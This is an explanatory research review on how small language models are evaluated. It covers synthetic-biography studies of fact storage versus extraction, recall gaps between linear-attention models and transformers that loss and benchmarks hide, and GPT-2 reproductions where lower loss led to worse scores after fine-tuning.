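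Planted test questions can also fail when similar questions end up in both the training data and the unseen comparison set. Hubble's developers included a set of questions about sentences with missing words. Models trained without the planted text scored close to zero on the set, while models trained with it scored over 50%, even on questions they had supposedly never seen. Wei and colleagues found that many questions share an opening sentence and differ only in what follows, and that some versions had gone into the training data while others had served as the unseen comparison. They therefore ruled out the set for measuring how memorisation changes with corpus size.

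Random canaries avoid that kind of overlap, but they may not represent the text that models memorise in practice. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with two versions of their TinyStories data. One contained the 100 repeated stories, and the other added random tokens after each of those stories. They tried to erase the memorised material by finding and switching off the neurons responsible. One of their two methods erased the random tokens with little harm to the model's other predictions, but it struggled with the natural stories. They conclude that a model stores memorised natural text partly in neurons it also uses for language in general. A method that removes every canary could therefore leave much of a model's memorised prose in place.

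## Biographies memorised but not usable in answers

In *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023), part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model that can recite a passage word for word may still be unable to answer a simple question about it. They say a model has stored a fact if it can reproduce the text that states it, and can extract the fact if it can also give it in answer to a question it has not seen. This difference is hard to study in models trained on web text. If such a model gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly, nobody can tell whether it learned the answer from a biography or from a quiz that asked the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore used biographies of invented people.

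### One hundred thousand invented people

Each of the 100,000 people had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Allen-Zhu and Li drew these at random, except for the work city, which was always where the employer had its headquarters. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, about 73 tokens long, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The sentences always came in the same order, and only the first gave the name. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The other five sentences refer to her as "she" and cover her childhood in Princeton, her university, her communications degree, her job at Meta and her work city, Menlo Park.

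The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter transformer, with roughly GPT-2's design, only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it to answer six questions about each person in half the group, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on questions about the other half and counted only exact answers as correct. The model had read both halves' biographies equally often, but it had never seen a question about anyone in the second half.

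### Few correct answers from a nearly perfect memory

After pretraining, the model predicted more than 99% of the attribute tokens in the biographies correctly. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning set, but only 9.7% of the questions about held-out people.

Birth dates account for much of that 9.7% average, since the model got 33% of them right. A model can also get 13.7% of the work cities right by always answering New York. If this one did no better, it averaged about 3% on the other four attributes. The result was the same with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for each person, and with 1,350 repetitions of each person during pretraining. Forgetting during fine-tuning does not explain the result either, because accuracy rose only slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small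 set of additions to them.

Presenting each person's facts in several forms during pretraining, which Allen-Zhu and Li call knowledge augmentation, did help. The table shows how the same network did after pretraining on different versions of the biographies. The last row shows a different remedy, mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining.

| Text in pretraining | Correct answers about held-out people |
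|---|---|
| One biography each, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography each, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings each, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording each, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings each, all shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography each in a fixed order, mixed with questions | 86.6% |

Training loss would not have identified the better model. The text is a random sequence of biographies, so even a model that has memorised all of them cannot predict whose biography comes next. With 100,000 biographies, that uncertainty is ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats per biography, which is 0.158 nats per token. With five versions of each, it is ln 500,000, or 13.1 nats per biography, which is 0.180 per token. The model with 96.6% correct answers, which was trained on five versions, therefore had a slightly higher minimum loss than the model with 9.7%. The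 two models trained on different text, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but comparing them would, if anything, have favoured the worse model.

Mixed training succeeded, so a network of this size can store the facts in a usable form even when each person has a single biography. The model first learned the facts about half the people from the questions, then connected them with those people's biographies, and only afterwards could answer questions about the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test, and note that mixed training is less practical than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. A network of 302 million parameters gave similar results on biographies that the language model Llama had rewritten in a more natural style, scoring 10.0% after fine-tuning and 77.7% after mixed training.

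### What the model ties each fact to

In the fixed order, the model reads a person's name, birth date, birth city, university and major before the employer. Any combination of these that identifies the person is enough to predict the employer. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, there are about 13 million pairs for 100,000 people, so more than 99% of people have a unique pair. A model that had learned "born on that date in that city, so employed by Meta" would have almost the same loss as one that had learned "Anya Briar Forger is employed by Meta". A question gives only the name, so only the second model could answer it.

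Allen-Zhu and Li used two activation probes to find out which kind of link their models had learned. One of them, the position probe, runs the pretrained model on a biography and records the last-layer activations just before each of the six attributes. A linear classifier then uses the activations at each position to predict all the attributes still to come. It should always succeed on the next attribute, since the model is about to produce it. If it can also predict an attribute from a much earlier position, the model has connected that attribute with the name or something else near the start.

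In the model trained on one biography per person in a fixed order, the classifier identified the employer with 99.5% accuracy just before the employer appeared. Just before the birth city, the university and the major, its accuracy was between 1.2% and 2.4%, compared with 1.5% for guessing. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifier predicted every attribute with at least 99.8% accuracy from the first position, before the model had read any of the attributes.

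The results for birth city show the stages in between. All the biographies in this table are shuffled, so the birth city can come at any point. The last row gives the share of biographies not yet mentioning the city in which it comes next.

| Text in pretraining | 1st position | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biography each | 19.2% | 22.9% | 28.5% | 36.8% | 53.3% | 100% |
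| One wording each, in five orders | 58.0% | 60.8% | 63.7% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 100% |
| Five wordings each | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Birth city comes next* | 16.7% | 20% | 25% | 33.3% | 50% | 100% |

With one shuffled biography per person, the probe's accuracy is never more than four points above the last row. The probe could evidently read the birth city only when the model was about to write it, and otherwise did little better than guessing. This helps explain why shuffling a single biography lowered the share of correct answers from 9.7% to 4.4%. Each person's facts still came in only one order, so the model could still use the preceding facts as cues. The birth date had always directly followed the name, but after shuffling it did so for only one person in six.

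Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that a birth date may become easier to read after a phrase such as "was born on", so the position probe's score can depend partly on the sentence rather than the name. In their second probe, the model reads only a person's full name, and a linear classifier tries to predict the six attributes from the last layer. Across all versions of the biographies, the classifier's accuracy closely followed the fine-tuned models' accuracy on held-out people. The classifier trains on half of the people, and most attributes are random, so it cannot work out the employer of someone in the other half from what it has learned about the first. A high score is therefore good evidence that the information comes from the model.

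A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a linear classifier might miss information that the model holds in a more complicated form. Allen-Zhu and Li tried training slight adjustments to the body of the network along with the position probe, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Fine-tuning the model on the questions also failed, even though it can change every weight.

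Further experiments tested the explanation by changing the data. In one, the sentences came in three pairs whose order varied, but the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major and the employer before the work city. The probe then became much better at predicting the second attribute of a pair once the first had appeared, even with moderate variety in the wording. So the model had tied the birth city partly to the birth date, because the date always came first.

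Even varied text may not be enough if the training task leads the model to link a fact to nearby words rather than to the person. Allen-Zhu and Li changed their network to predict missing words from the text on both sides, as BERT does. After fine-tuning on questions, it did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. They suggest that a missing "Bellevue" is easiest to predict from the "WA" next to it, so training does little to connect the city with the person.

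### Help from other people's biographies

A developer can't rewrite every document, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether rewriting some of them helps with the rest. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five differently worded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 people kept a single shuffled biography each. They pretrained a model on both groups, fine-tuned it only on questions about the celebrities, and asked it about the others. Accuracy rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

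The text about the people in the test was the same with and without the celebrities, so the gain came from how the model had learned to store facts about people in general. With the celebrities included, both probes could read the ordinary people's attributes more directly from their names. Replacing the celebrities with Wikipedia and books improved the model's English, but the model still struggled with the questions. The celebrities also helped less when their biographies differed in format from the others, for instance when only one group had shuffled sentences.

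### Later tests of the account

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer of 44 million parameters on similar biographies and used its loss to test its knowledge. They measured the loss only on the attributes, in sentences whose wording the model had not seen for that person. Each attribute had 25 templates, and they held back a different five for each person. Their baseline was the loss of a model that knows which values are possible but nothing about any individual, about 6.8 nats per attribute given the number of possible values. A model can score below that baseline only if it has learned something about particular people.

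The loss on the attributes fell quickly to the baseline and stayed there for a time almost proportional to the number of people before falling further. During this plateau, the model's attention shifted towards the name when it was about to predict an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. The connection from the name to the attribute evidently has to form before the model can learn many individual facts.

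Like Allen-Zhu and Li, they found that shuffling the sentences was crucial and that some variety in the wording was necessary. They also partly explain the celebrity effect. When some people appear much more often than others, the plateau is shorter, because the model sees enough about a few people to form the connection early and can then use it for everyone. They used accuracy on the attributes as a stand-in for how well a fine-tuned model would answer questions, rather than testing their models on questions, because fine-tuning at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute.

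Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three models that already had ordinary pretraining. The models had 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, which makes them somewhat larger than small models, and were fine-tuned on the biographies of 10,000 invented people. One version of each model trained on the biographies first and then on questions about half of the people, while the other trained on both together. Both versions learned the biographies and the training questions, but mixed training did better on the held-out people by more than 38 points, so earlier training on varied web text had not removed the problem.

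To find the difference inside the models, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read an attribute from a model's activations on a question about a person, then applied it to the activations on that person's biography. In the Llama model trained in two stages, the classifier could read most facts from the biography but far fewer from the question. When the input was only the name and the phrase introducing the attribute, the classifier reached 48% of its full-context accuracy on a person's occupation, compared with 82% after mixed training. This is consistent with the account that a model trained on the biographies alone ties a fact to all the text before it.

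The strongest challenge to the need for varied wording comes from Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They had a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters memorise invented facts in a single fixed form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new token with no meaning. After 20 passes, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. After one further pass of fine-tuning on half of the facts, using a single question wording, its accuracy on the other half was 76%. Fine-tuning worked better when the model had memorised the facts for longer. In a test on 100 facts about authors, accuracy on new question wordings after fine-tuning was 35% with three passes of memorisation and 98% with ten.

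This result fits the explanation in terms of cues, but not the view that memorising a fixed text always makes a fact unusable. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the relation marker separates the name from the answer, so the model has little else to tie the answer to. Wu and colleagues also used a model that already understood questions about mothers. Extraction from the biographies probably suffered because other facts always came first, rather than because of repetition itself.

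Even so, many researchers have adopted varied text as a design rule. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites the finding that five versions are enough, but generates 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language to better resemble natural text.

### Storage or the question

The model answers questions in the same wording almost perfectly for people in the fine-tuning set, and the name-only probe fails without any question, so the wording doesn't explain the failure. The information isn't missing either, since the model can write out the biography. Zhang and colleagues call a fact stored if the model can produce it in the biography, so they place the failure in retrieval. Allen-Zhu and Li trace it to pretraining, where the model stores the fact in a form that fine-tuning often can't repair. Both descriptions fit the results. The model has stored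 "after this text comes Meta" but not "Anya Briar Forger works for Meta", and whether it has stored the fact depends on which of these we mean.

A model that has memorised a single biography of each person can presumably get round the failure by starting from the name and reciting the text until it reaches the employer. Much larger models show something similar. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have encoded 95 to 98% of the facts in its test, yet cannot directly recall 26 to 34% of them. When the models reason at length before answering, the failures drop to 11 or 12%.

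A model can also recall facts when asked directly but fail to combine them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on facts they had not seen. The models then recalled 97 to 100% of the facts but answered only 5 to 18% of questions that required combining two of them, such as which drug targets the protein found in a given tissue. Copying a model's own activations for the subject of the question from one layer to another, which added no new information, raised accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 7.8% to 44.0%. The researchers chose the most effective layers knowing the right answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what better routing between layers could recover. They also observe that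 once a model has memorised the facts, its training loss is too small to change the weights much further, so facts stored in the wrong layers may stay there.

A wrong answer from a small model trained on natural text is more likely to mean that the model has not stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that, in the open Gemma 3 models, increasing size improved storage of facts more than recall, so recall failures made up a growing share of errors.

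## Architectures that tie on standard scores but not on recall

The biographies tested whether a model can retrieve a fact from its weights. A model also has to retrieve facts from its prompt, such as a name that appeared two pages earlier, and how well it does this depends heavily on its architecture. Some architectures match transformers on benchmarks and held-out loss but often fail to find a fact in the prompt.

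### Memory of a fixed size

Attention in a transformer uses every earlier token separately, so the model has to store data for each one, and its memory and computation per token grow with the length of the text. Linear models instead update a fixed-size memory after every token. Their computation per token stays the same however long the text is, which makes them attractive for long documents.

Gated linear attention (GLA) is one of the simplest linear designs. For each token, the network computes a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, the content to store there. The memory is a matrix S, and each token changes it as follows:

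new S = decay × old S + v kᵀ

To look something up, the network multiplies S by a query. Suppose the memory holds two facts whose keys have length 1, so that S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, and the query equals k₁. The result is

S k₁ = v₁ + (k₁·k₂) v₂

The network retrieves v₁ alone only if the two keys are at right angles. If the keys are similar, part of the second value leaks into the answer. Every other token can add interference too, and the decay weakens v₁ in the meantime. Attention also compares a query with keys, but it stores the earlier tokens separately and can put nearly all its weight on one of them.

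Other linear models have more complex updates. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) reads what the memory already returns for the new key, then writes only the correction. Mamba2, a state-space model, carries a set of hidden numbers from token to token and learns how much of them to keep at each step.

### Where the loss gap lay in 2023

Architectures without attention used to have a visibly higher loss than transformers. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) looked for the tokens responsible for the gap. They trained 17 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile. Some were transformers, and most of the rest were gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights fixed in training, whereas attention computes its weights from the text.

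The researchers counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text but at most 1,250 times in the training data. If a document mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" qualifies. The "the" in a common pair like "of the" does not, because a model can learn that pair from its training data. The rule selected 6.4% of the tokens. The table shows the loss, in nats, of three models with about 350 to 360 million parameters.

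| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |

RWKV's overall loss was only 0.03 nats higher than the transformer's, and its loss was slightly lower on tokens that did not need recall. On the recall tokens its loss was 0.65 nats higher, so it typically assigned the right token a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.50 for the transformer. The weakness persisted in larger models, as a transformer with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

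Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the average gap between the two classes to recall tokens. The share varies from about 40% to 100% between designs, and for some models the published losses imply a lower share than the paper reports, such as about 70% instead of 98% for the Hyena model in the table. Their rule for identifying recall tokens is also rough, since it includes pairs that recur by coincidence and leaves out recall of anything in different words. But an experiment supports the main finding. Adding attention to an attention-free network, only at repeated pairs and in under 10% of its layers, closed more than 80% of the gap on recall tokens.

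Earlier researchers missed this weakness because their recall probe was too easy, and gated convolutions solved it perfectly. Its artificial sequences contained one question each, always in the same place, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. When Arora and colleagues put several questions into each sequence, the difference between the designs reappeared.

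### Artificial tasks that pull the designs apart

By 2025, linear models were scoring about as well as transformers in many published comparisons. Allen-Zhu compared transformers, GLA, GDN and Mamba2 at a size typical of university research, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and found that chance alone shifted benchmark scores by 2 to 4%. Most differences between the designs were smaller than those between seeds of one transformer. On two tests that ask a model to extract facts from documents, eight seeds of the same network differed by up to 8 points on one and 9 on the other. Perplexity on Wikipedia text varied much less between seeds.

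Allen-Zhu therefore built five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill, and trained small networks from scratch on one task at a time. Most of the networks had fewer than 100 million parameters. Every architecture was trained on the same examples in the same order for the same number of steps, and the study reports the best result across several learning rates.

In the Depo task, the prompt lists links between made-up names, such as "a leads to b", with each name leading to exactly one other. The question gives a name and a number k, and the network must produce the name k links further on without writing the steps in between. In the harder version, each name takes five to seven tokens, the prompt has up to 125 names, and k goes up to 16.

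Capo measures how many bits of fact a network stores per parameter. It trains the network on biographies of invented people. The network sees each person 100 times, and the wording varies so that the facts become usable. Brevo gives the network a set of dependencies and asks it to list, in a valid order, everything that one item depends on, directly or indirectly.

A fair comparison needed one more change. Mamba2 and GDN come with a small component that mixes each token's vector with those of its neighbours, and the transformer and GLA lacked it. Without this component, Mamba2 fell to GLA's level. Allen-Zhu turned it into a separate part, the Canon layer, that fits into any of the designs:

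new h(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t−1) + w₂h(t−2) + w₃h(t−3)

Here h(t) is the vector at position t and the w's are learned weights. A Canon layer gives each token direct information about what came just before it, which otherwise requires one of the two attention heads needed for copying. The layer increases the number of parameters by less than half a percent.

| Task | Skill | Result with Canon layers in every design |
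|---|---|---|
| Depo | Following links in the prompt | Transformers follow 8 links where linear models follow 4, or 16 against 4 in the harder version |
| Capo | Storing facts in the weights | Linear models store about 40% more per parameter |
| Brevo | Tracing many dependencies at once | GDN equals or slightly beats the transformers; Mamba2 is last |

The designs have opposite strengths, so their scores can be equal on a test that mixes the skills. The linear models do poorly on Depo even though they have enough memory. The links in a typical prompt of the harder version amount to fewer than 1,700 bits, and Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers. But the linear models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two links, and the errors compound over a longer chain. Allen-Zhu concludes that linear models lose information while compressing the text or reading it back.

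These results measure how fast each design learns a skill from plentiful examples, and a design that failed might succeed with longer training. They don't show whether the ranking carries over to models trained on ordinary text, which contains few puzzles like Depo.

### Five birth years

In November 2026, Allen-Zhu published a much larger comparison of 64 training runs, using models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each run used one or two trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a web corpus whose makers had rewritten part of the text in varied wording. Only the 1.3-billion-parameter models are small in the sense used here. The linear models were Mamba2 and improved versions of the other two designs, GLA5 and GDN2, all with the same amount of memory. The comparison included each design with and without Canon layers, giving 24 combinations of design and size at one trillion tokens.

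The recall test consists of five sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of 1987", followed by a request for one person's year. The names are random and the years are all different, so a model can't answer from its training data, and choosing among the five years at random would score 20%. Only the amount of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences varies. Each score comes from 1,000 prompts, so the random choice of prompts accounts for at most about three points.

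| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| 500 | 99.5% or more | 72–98% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% at 8 billion parameters | At most 73.3% at any size |
| 4,000 | 94.6% at 8 billion parameters, with Canon | At most 50.2% at 8 billion parameters |

The first row shows that the linear models can process the question correctly. At every size and every other length in the table, the weaker transformer beat the best linear model. Allen-Zhu did not repeat the runs with other seeds because one run at 8 billion parameters takes about 40,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. With a gap this large and the same ordering at all three sizes, an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the result. The set-up also favoured the linear models somewhat. At the two smaller sizes they had trained on passages three or four times as long as those used for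 the transformers, and Allen-Zhu tried one more learning rate for them than for the transformers.

The gap may be smaller for facts in general, because the question always concerns the first of the five people. That person's sentence is the oldest in the prompt and therefore the hardest to recall for a model whose memory fades. Questions about the last person would show how much of the gap is due to the sentence's age.

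The transformers' advantage also depends on the prompt being no longer than the texts they trained on. At 4,000 unrelated tokens, where the whole prompt can exceed that length, the plain 1.3-billion-parameter transformer scored 39.8%. The version with Canon layers, which also used a reduced form of the usual position signal, scored 93.1%. At 5,000 tokens, the plain transformers scored between 0 and 2.6%, and the best linear models beat them.

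### Level benchmarks and level perplexity

The same linear models score very well on standard tests. The next table gives each model's average score over 13 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge or common sense, and its per-word perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Design | Average, 1.3 billion parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion | Average, 8 billion parameters | Perplexity, 8 billion |
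|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 | 13.67 | 66.9 | 9.60 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 | 13.65 | 67.3 | 9.36 |
| Transformer + Canon | 58.9 | 13.17 | 67.7 | 9.19 |
| GLA5 + Canon | 59.7 | 13.38 | 68.0 | 9.22 |
| GDN2 + Canon | 59.4 | 13.47 | 68.2 | 9.20 |

With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 beat the corresponding transformer on the benchmark average at every size. A developer who chose by that average would pick a linear model that often fails to recall a birth year after a page or two of other text.

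The developer could not have predicted the gap in recall from perplexity either. At 8 billion parameters, GDN2 and the transformer, both with Canon layers, differ by 0.001 nats per word. With 2,000 unrelated tokens in the prompt, the transformer found the birth year more than 97% of the time and GDN2 at most 68.2%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the plain transformer and Mamba2 are within 0.002 nats of each other, and the transformer again recalled more reliably at every length up to 4,000 tokens.

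These are held-out losses, and the training losses may not be as close. Allen-Zhu has released the training-loss curves of all 64 runs, but the paper compares curves only among the linear models. At the two smaller sizes, a comparison across families would be hard to interpret because the families train on passages of different lengths. Longer passages give a model more preceding text to help it predict each token, which lowers its loss whatever the design. Allen-Zhu also reports each score at whichever learning rate gave the best result, so a design's perplexity and its birth-year score may come from different runs.

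As with the rare sums in the earlier example, a weakness in long-range recall may affect too few tokens to show in the average loss, and a small advantage on the other tokens could cancel its effect. Such an advantage could come from storing more facts per parameter, as linear models do on Capo. Splitting the loss by token, as Arora and colleagues did for older designs, would test this explanation directly. RWKV's small lead on tokens that did not need recall is consistent with it.

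Allen-Zhu warned in 2025 that models like Mamba often reach a lower perplexity early in training because they memorise quickly, but still do badly on complex reasoning. If so, choosing a model by its perplexity early in training would favour the wrong design for some uses.

### Two designs whose losses coincide

Architectures with equal losses sometimes perform alike on benchmarks too. With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 had almost the same training loss throughout training at all three sizes. Because both were trained on the same batches in the same order, even the small rises and falls of their loss curves lined up. Their benchmark averages differed by at most 0.3 points at every size. On MMLU, GDN2 led by about a point at the two larger sizes, and GLA5 led by 0.4 points at the smallest.

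Their recall also appears to be close. One measure of recall is JRT, a group of tests in which a model answers from a passage in the prompt.

| Parameters | GLA5 + Canon | GDN2 + Canon | Transformer + Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 54.5 | 54.3 | 57.8 |
| 3 billion | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 61.7 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

On the birth-year test with 500 unrelated tokens, all the linear models with 8 billion parameters scored between 94.9% and 98.2%, so these two were at most 3.3 points apart. This is only modest evidence that similar losses led to similar recall, because all the linear models scored within about two points of one another on JRT, including pairs whose losses differed.

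A plausible cause of the coincidence is that Canon layers give both models access to the last few tokens. Without Canon layers, GLA5's training loss stayed above GDN2's at every size, and Allen-Zhu infers that much of what GDN's more elaborate update contributes is this same access. Once both designs have it, they work in nearly the same way, with the same kind of memory and the same weakness. A transformer reaches a similar loss in a different way, so a tie in loss between a transformer and a linear model is much weaker evidence of equal skills than a tie between these two.

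Canon layers also lowered training loss most for GLA5 and least for Mamba2 in all eight combinations of model size and learning rate, in line with their effect on the benchmark average. The exception to this agreement is Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters. Canon layers improved its WikiText perplexity from 13.65 to 13.56, but its MMLU score was 2 to 3 points lower with them throughout the second half of training.

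Some ties disappear with a more sensitive experiment. In the 2025 runs on 100 billion tokens, adding Canon layers to a transformer made no difference distinguishable from seed variation. In the runs on more tokens, transformers with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison with plain transformers. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers matched the plain one's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. These larger runs also used better training text, so Allen-Zhu can't tell whether the text or the additional tokens made the effect visible.

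### A needle that is too easy to find

Researchers measure recall more often with needle-in-a-haystack tests than with tests like the birth-year one. These tests hide one odd sentence, such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041", in a long text, and the model must then give the number. Allen-Zhu ran such a test on the same models. At 500 tokens, all 24 combinations of design and size scored between 99.4% and 100%, including the linear models that had scored as low as 72% on birth years. The 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 and GDN2 models also scored 100% on one version of the test at 8,000 tokens, twice the length of their training passages.

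Allen-Zhu attributes the difference to how much the needle stands out. An announcement of a magic number looks unlike the text around it, which gives the model a strong signal to keep it, while a birth year in a text about people looks like the rest of the text. The linear models' recall was still imperfect when the birth years were replaced with cities, college names or full birth dates, so the result is not specific to years.

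However, the two tests also differ in the number of facts. The needle test has one needle, while the birth-year test has five facts in the same form, and the model must return the one that belongs to a particular name. In a linear memory, five sentences about births are likely to have similar keys, which lets one value leak into another. A prompt with a single birth year would separate the two explanations. The older artificial recall task had a similar fault because it used only one question per sequence, and attention-free models passed it too.

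Passage-based tests fall between these extremes. On JRT, the stronger transformer led the best linear model by about 3 points at every size, a much smaller gap than on birth years. The JRT questions also depend on reading comprehension. Half of the JRT scores come from prompts that repeat the passage and the question, which lets a linear model process the passage again after seeing the question.

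Standard scores matter to current designs because many new models mix attention with linear layers. *Olmo Hybrid* describes a hybrid that outperformed Olmo 3, an open transformer, on standard evaluations. Allen-Zhu proposes that the linear layers in these models supply knowledge and the attention layers recall information from the prompt. Training hybrids with different amounts of attention and running the birth-year test on each would check this proposal.

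### A two-hop question that is too hard to rank anyone

A test can also fail to separate models because nearly all of them score at the bottom of its scale. Allen-Zhu extended the birth-year test by one step. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. The model has to find which of the first three that person is matched with, then look up the year. Without unrelated text, the prompt is seven short sentences, or about 100 tokens. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

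Every combination except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of chance. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 unrelated tokens were added. The models in the 2025 study had scored 30 to 36%, also no better than chance. Neither hybrids nor other wordings of the question helped.

A tie at this level doesn't show which design would learn the skill better. A transformer and a linear model get the same score if neither can follow a link, though Depo showed that small transformers learn to follow links much faster than linear models when both train on examples. The difference between the designs therefore appears only where the training text contains examples of the skill. Depo supplies these examples and takes 100 to 1,000 times less computing than a run on a trillion tokens of web text. Allen-Zhu recommends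 adding such examples to ordinary training text from an early stage.

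## GPT-2-sized models with lower loss and worse results after fine-tuning

Allen-Zhu compared models as they came out of pretraining, but developers who want a small model for a particular job usually fine-tune it first. They need to know which pretrained model will be better after fine-tuning, and it isn't always the one with the lower held-out loss. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, a series of blog posts by Giles Thomas from the summer of 2026, investigates a case in which the model with the lower loss did worse after fine-tuning.

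### Lower loss, lower score

Thomas trained more than a dozen copies of GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model OpenAI released in 2019. He trained most of them on about 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, and measured held-out loss on another 19.7 million tokens from the same collection. The loss figures are comparable because his models and OpenAI's use the same tokenizer and he scored them all on the same text.

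Thomas also wanted to measure how useful the models were. He fine-tuned each one on part of Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by a larger language model, until the loss on held-back Alpaca examples began to rise. Each model then answered 110 test instructions, and GPT-5.5 marked the answers out of 100. The table shows eight of the 18 models he compared.

| Model | Training text | Held-out loss (nats) | Score after fine-tuning |
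|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (OpenAI) | WebText | 3.231 | 42.9 |
| Thomas, 6.4 billion different tokens | FineWeb | 3.325 | 18.8 |
| Thomas, 3.2 billion tokens read twice | FineWeb | 3.326 | 18.5 |
| Thomas, 3.2 billion tokens, attention bias | FineWeb | 3.419 | 17.5 |
| Thomas, 3.2 billion tokens, no attention bias | FineWeb | 3.420 | 20.3 |
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | WebText | 3.500 | 25.7 |
| Thomas, early local run | FineWeb | 3.944 | 8.7 |
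| Thomas, educational pages | FineWeb-Edu | 4.167 | 17.6 |

Five of Thomas's 16 models had a lower loss than GPT-2 small, but GPT-2 small scored higher than all 16 after fine-tuning. The model with a loss of 3.419 had looked like a success. It took 37 hours to train, and his best earlier model had reached only 3.538, slightly worse than GPT-2 small (Thomas, 2026, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*).

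His first experiment tested whether OpenAI had trained for longer. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that about 20 training tokens per parameter give the best model for a fixed amount of computing, and Thomas had followed that rule. OpenAI trained GPT-2 three years before the study. Thomas estimates that WebText, its unpublished training corpus, held about 10 billion tokens and that training went through it about 42 times, though he calls the numbers shaky. He therefore trained two more models for twice as long as his existing ones. Before training them, he gave a 70% probability that both would score higher after fine-tuning than the existing models, and 90% that they would still score lower than GPT-2 small.

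Doubling the training lowered the loss by 0.09 nats, to 3.325 and 3.326 in the two models. That drop is about ten times the typical gap between two seeds in the earlier examples. They scored 18.8 and 18.5, against 17.5 for the same design with half the training. When GPT-5.5 marked the same answers a second time, the three scores were 18.5, 19.5 and 18.3. Thomas could not distinguish any gain in the score from noise.

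### How far to trust the score

The judge causes some of that noise. GPT-5.5 scores every model's answer to a question in one prompt, in shuffled order, so it should treat the models alike on that question, but its strictness varies from one occasion to the next. Thomas explains that if a model names Sarah Palin as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the judge may give it 0 for being wrong or 5 for at least naming a person. He regards a difference of a point or two as noise. GPT-2 small's eight-point lead over the 3.419 model is much larger.

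Fine-tuning a model again can change its score more than marking its answers again. In an earlier round described in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* (Thomas, 2026), GPT-5.4 marked the same saved answers from GPT-2 small three times and scored them 19.3, 19.4 and 18.4. After GPT-2 small was fine-tuned again, it scored 24.9. One of Thomas's own models fell from 17.1 to 13.6, and its validation loss began to rise after four passes through the data instead of six. GPT-2 small came second to GPT-2 medium in every round, but its lead over the best of Thomas's models ranged from 0.4 to 10.6 points. We can therefore be fairly sure that GPT-2 small is ahead of Thomas's models, but much less sure of the size of its lead.

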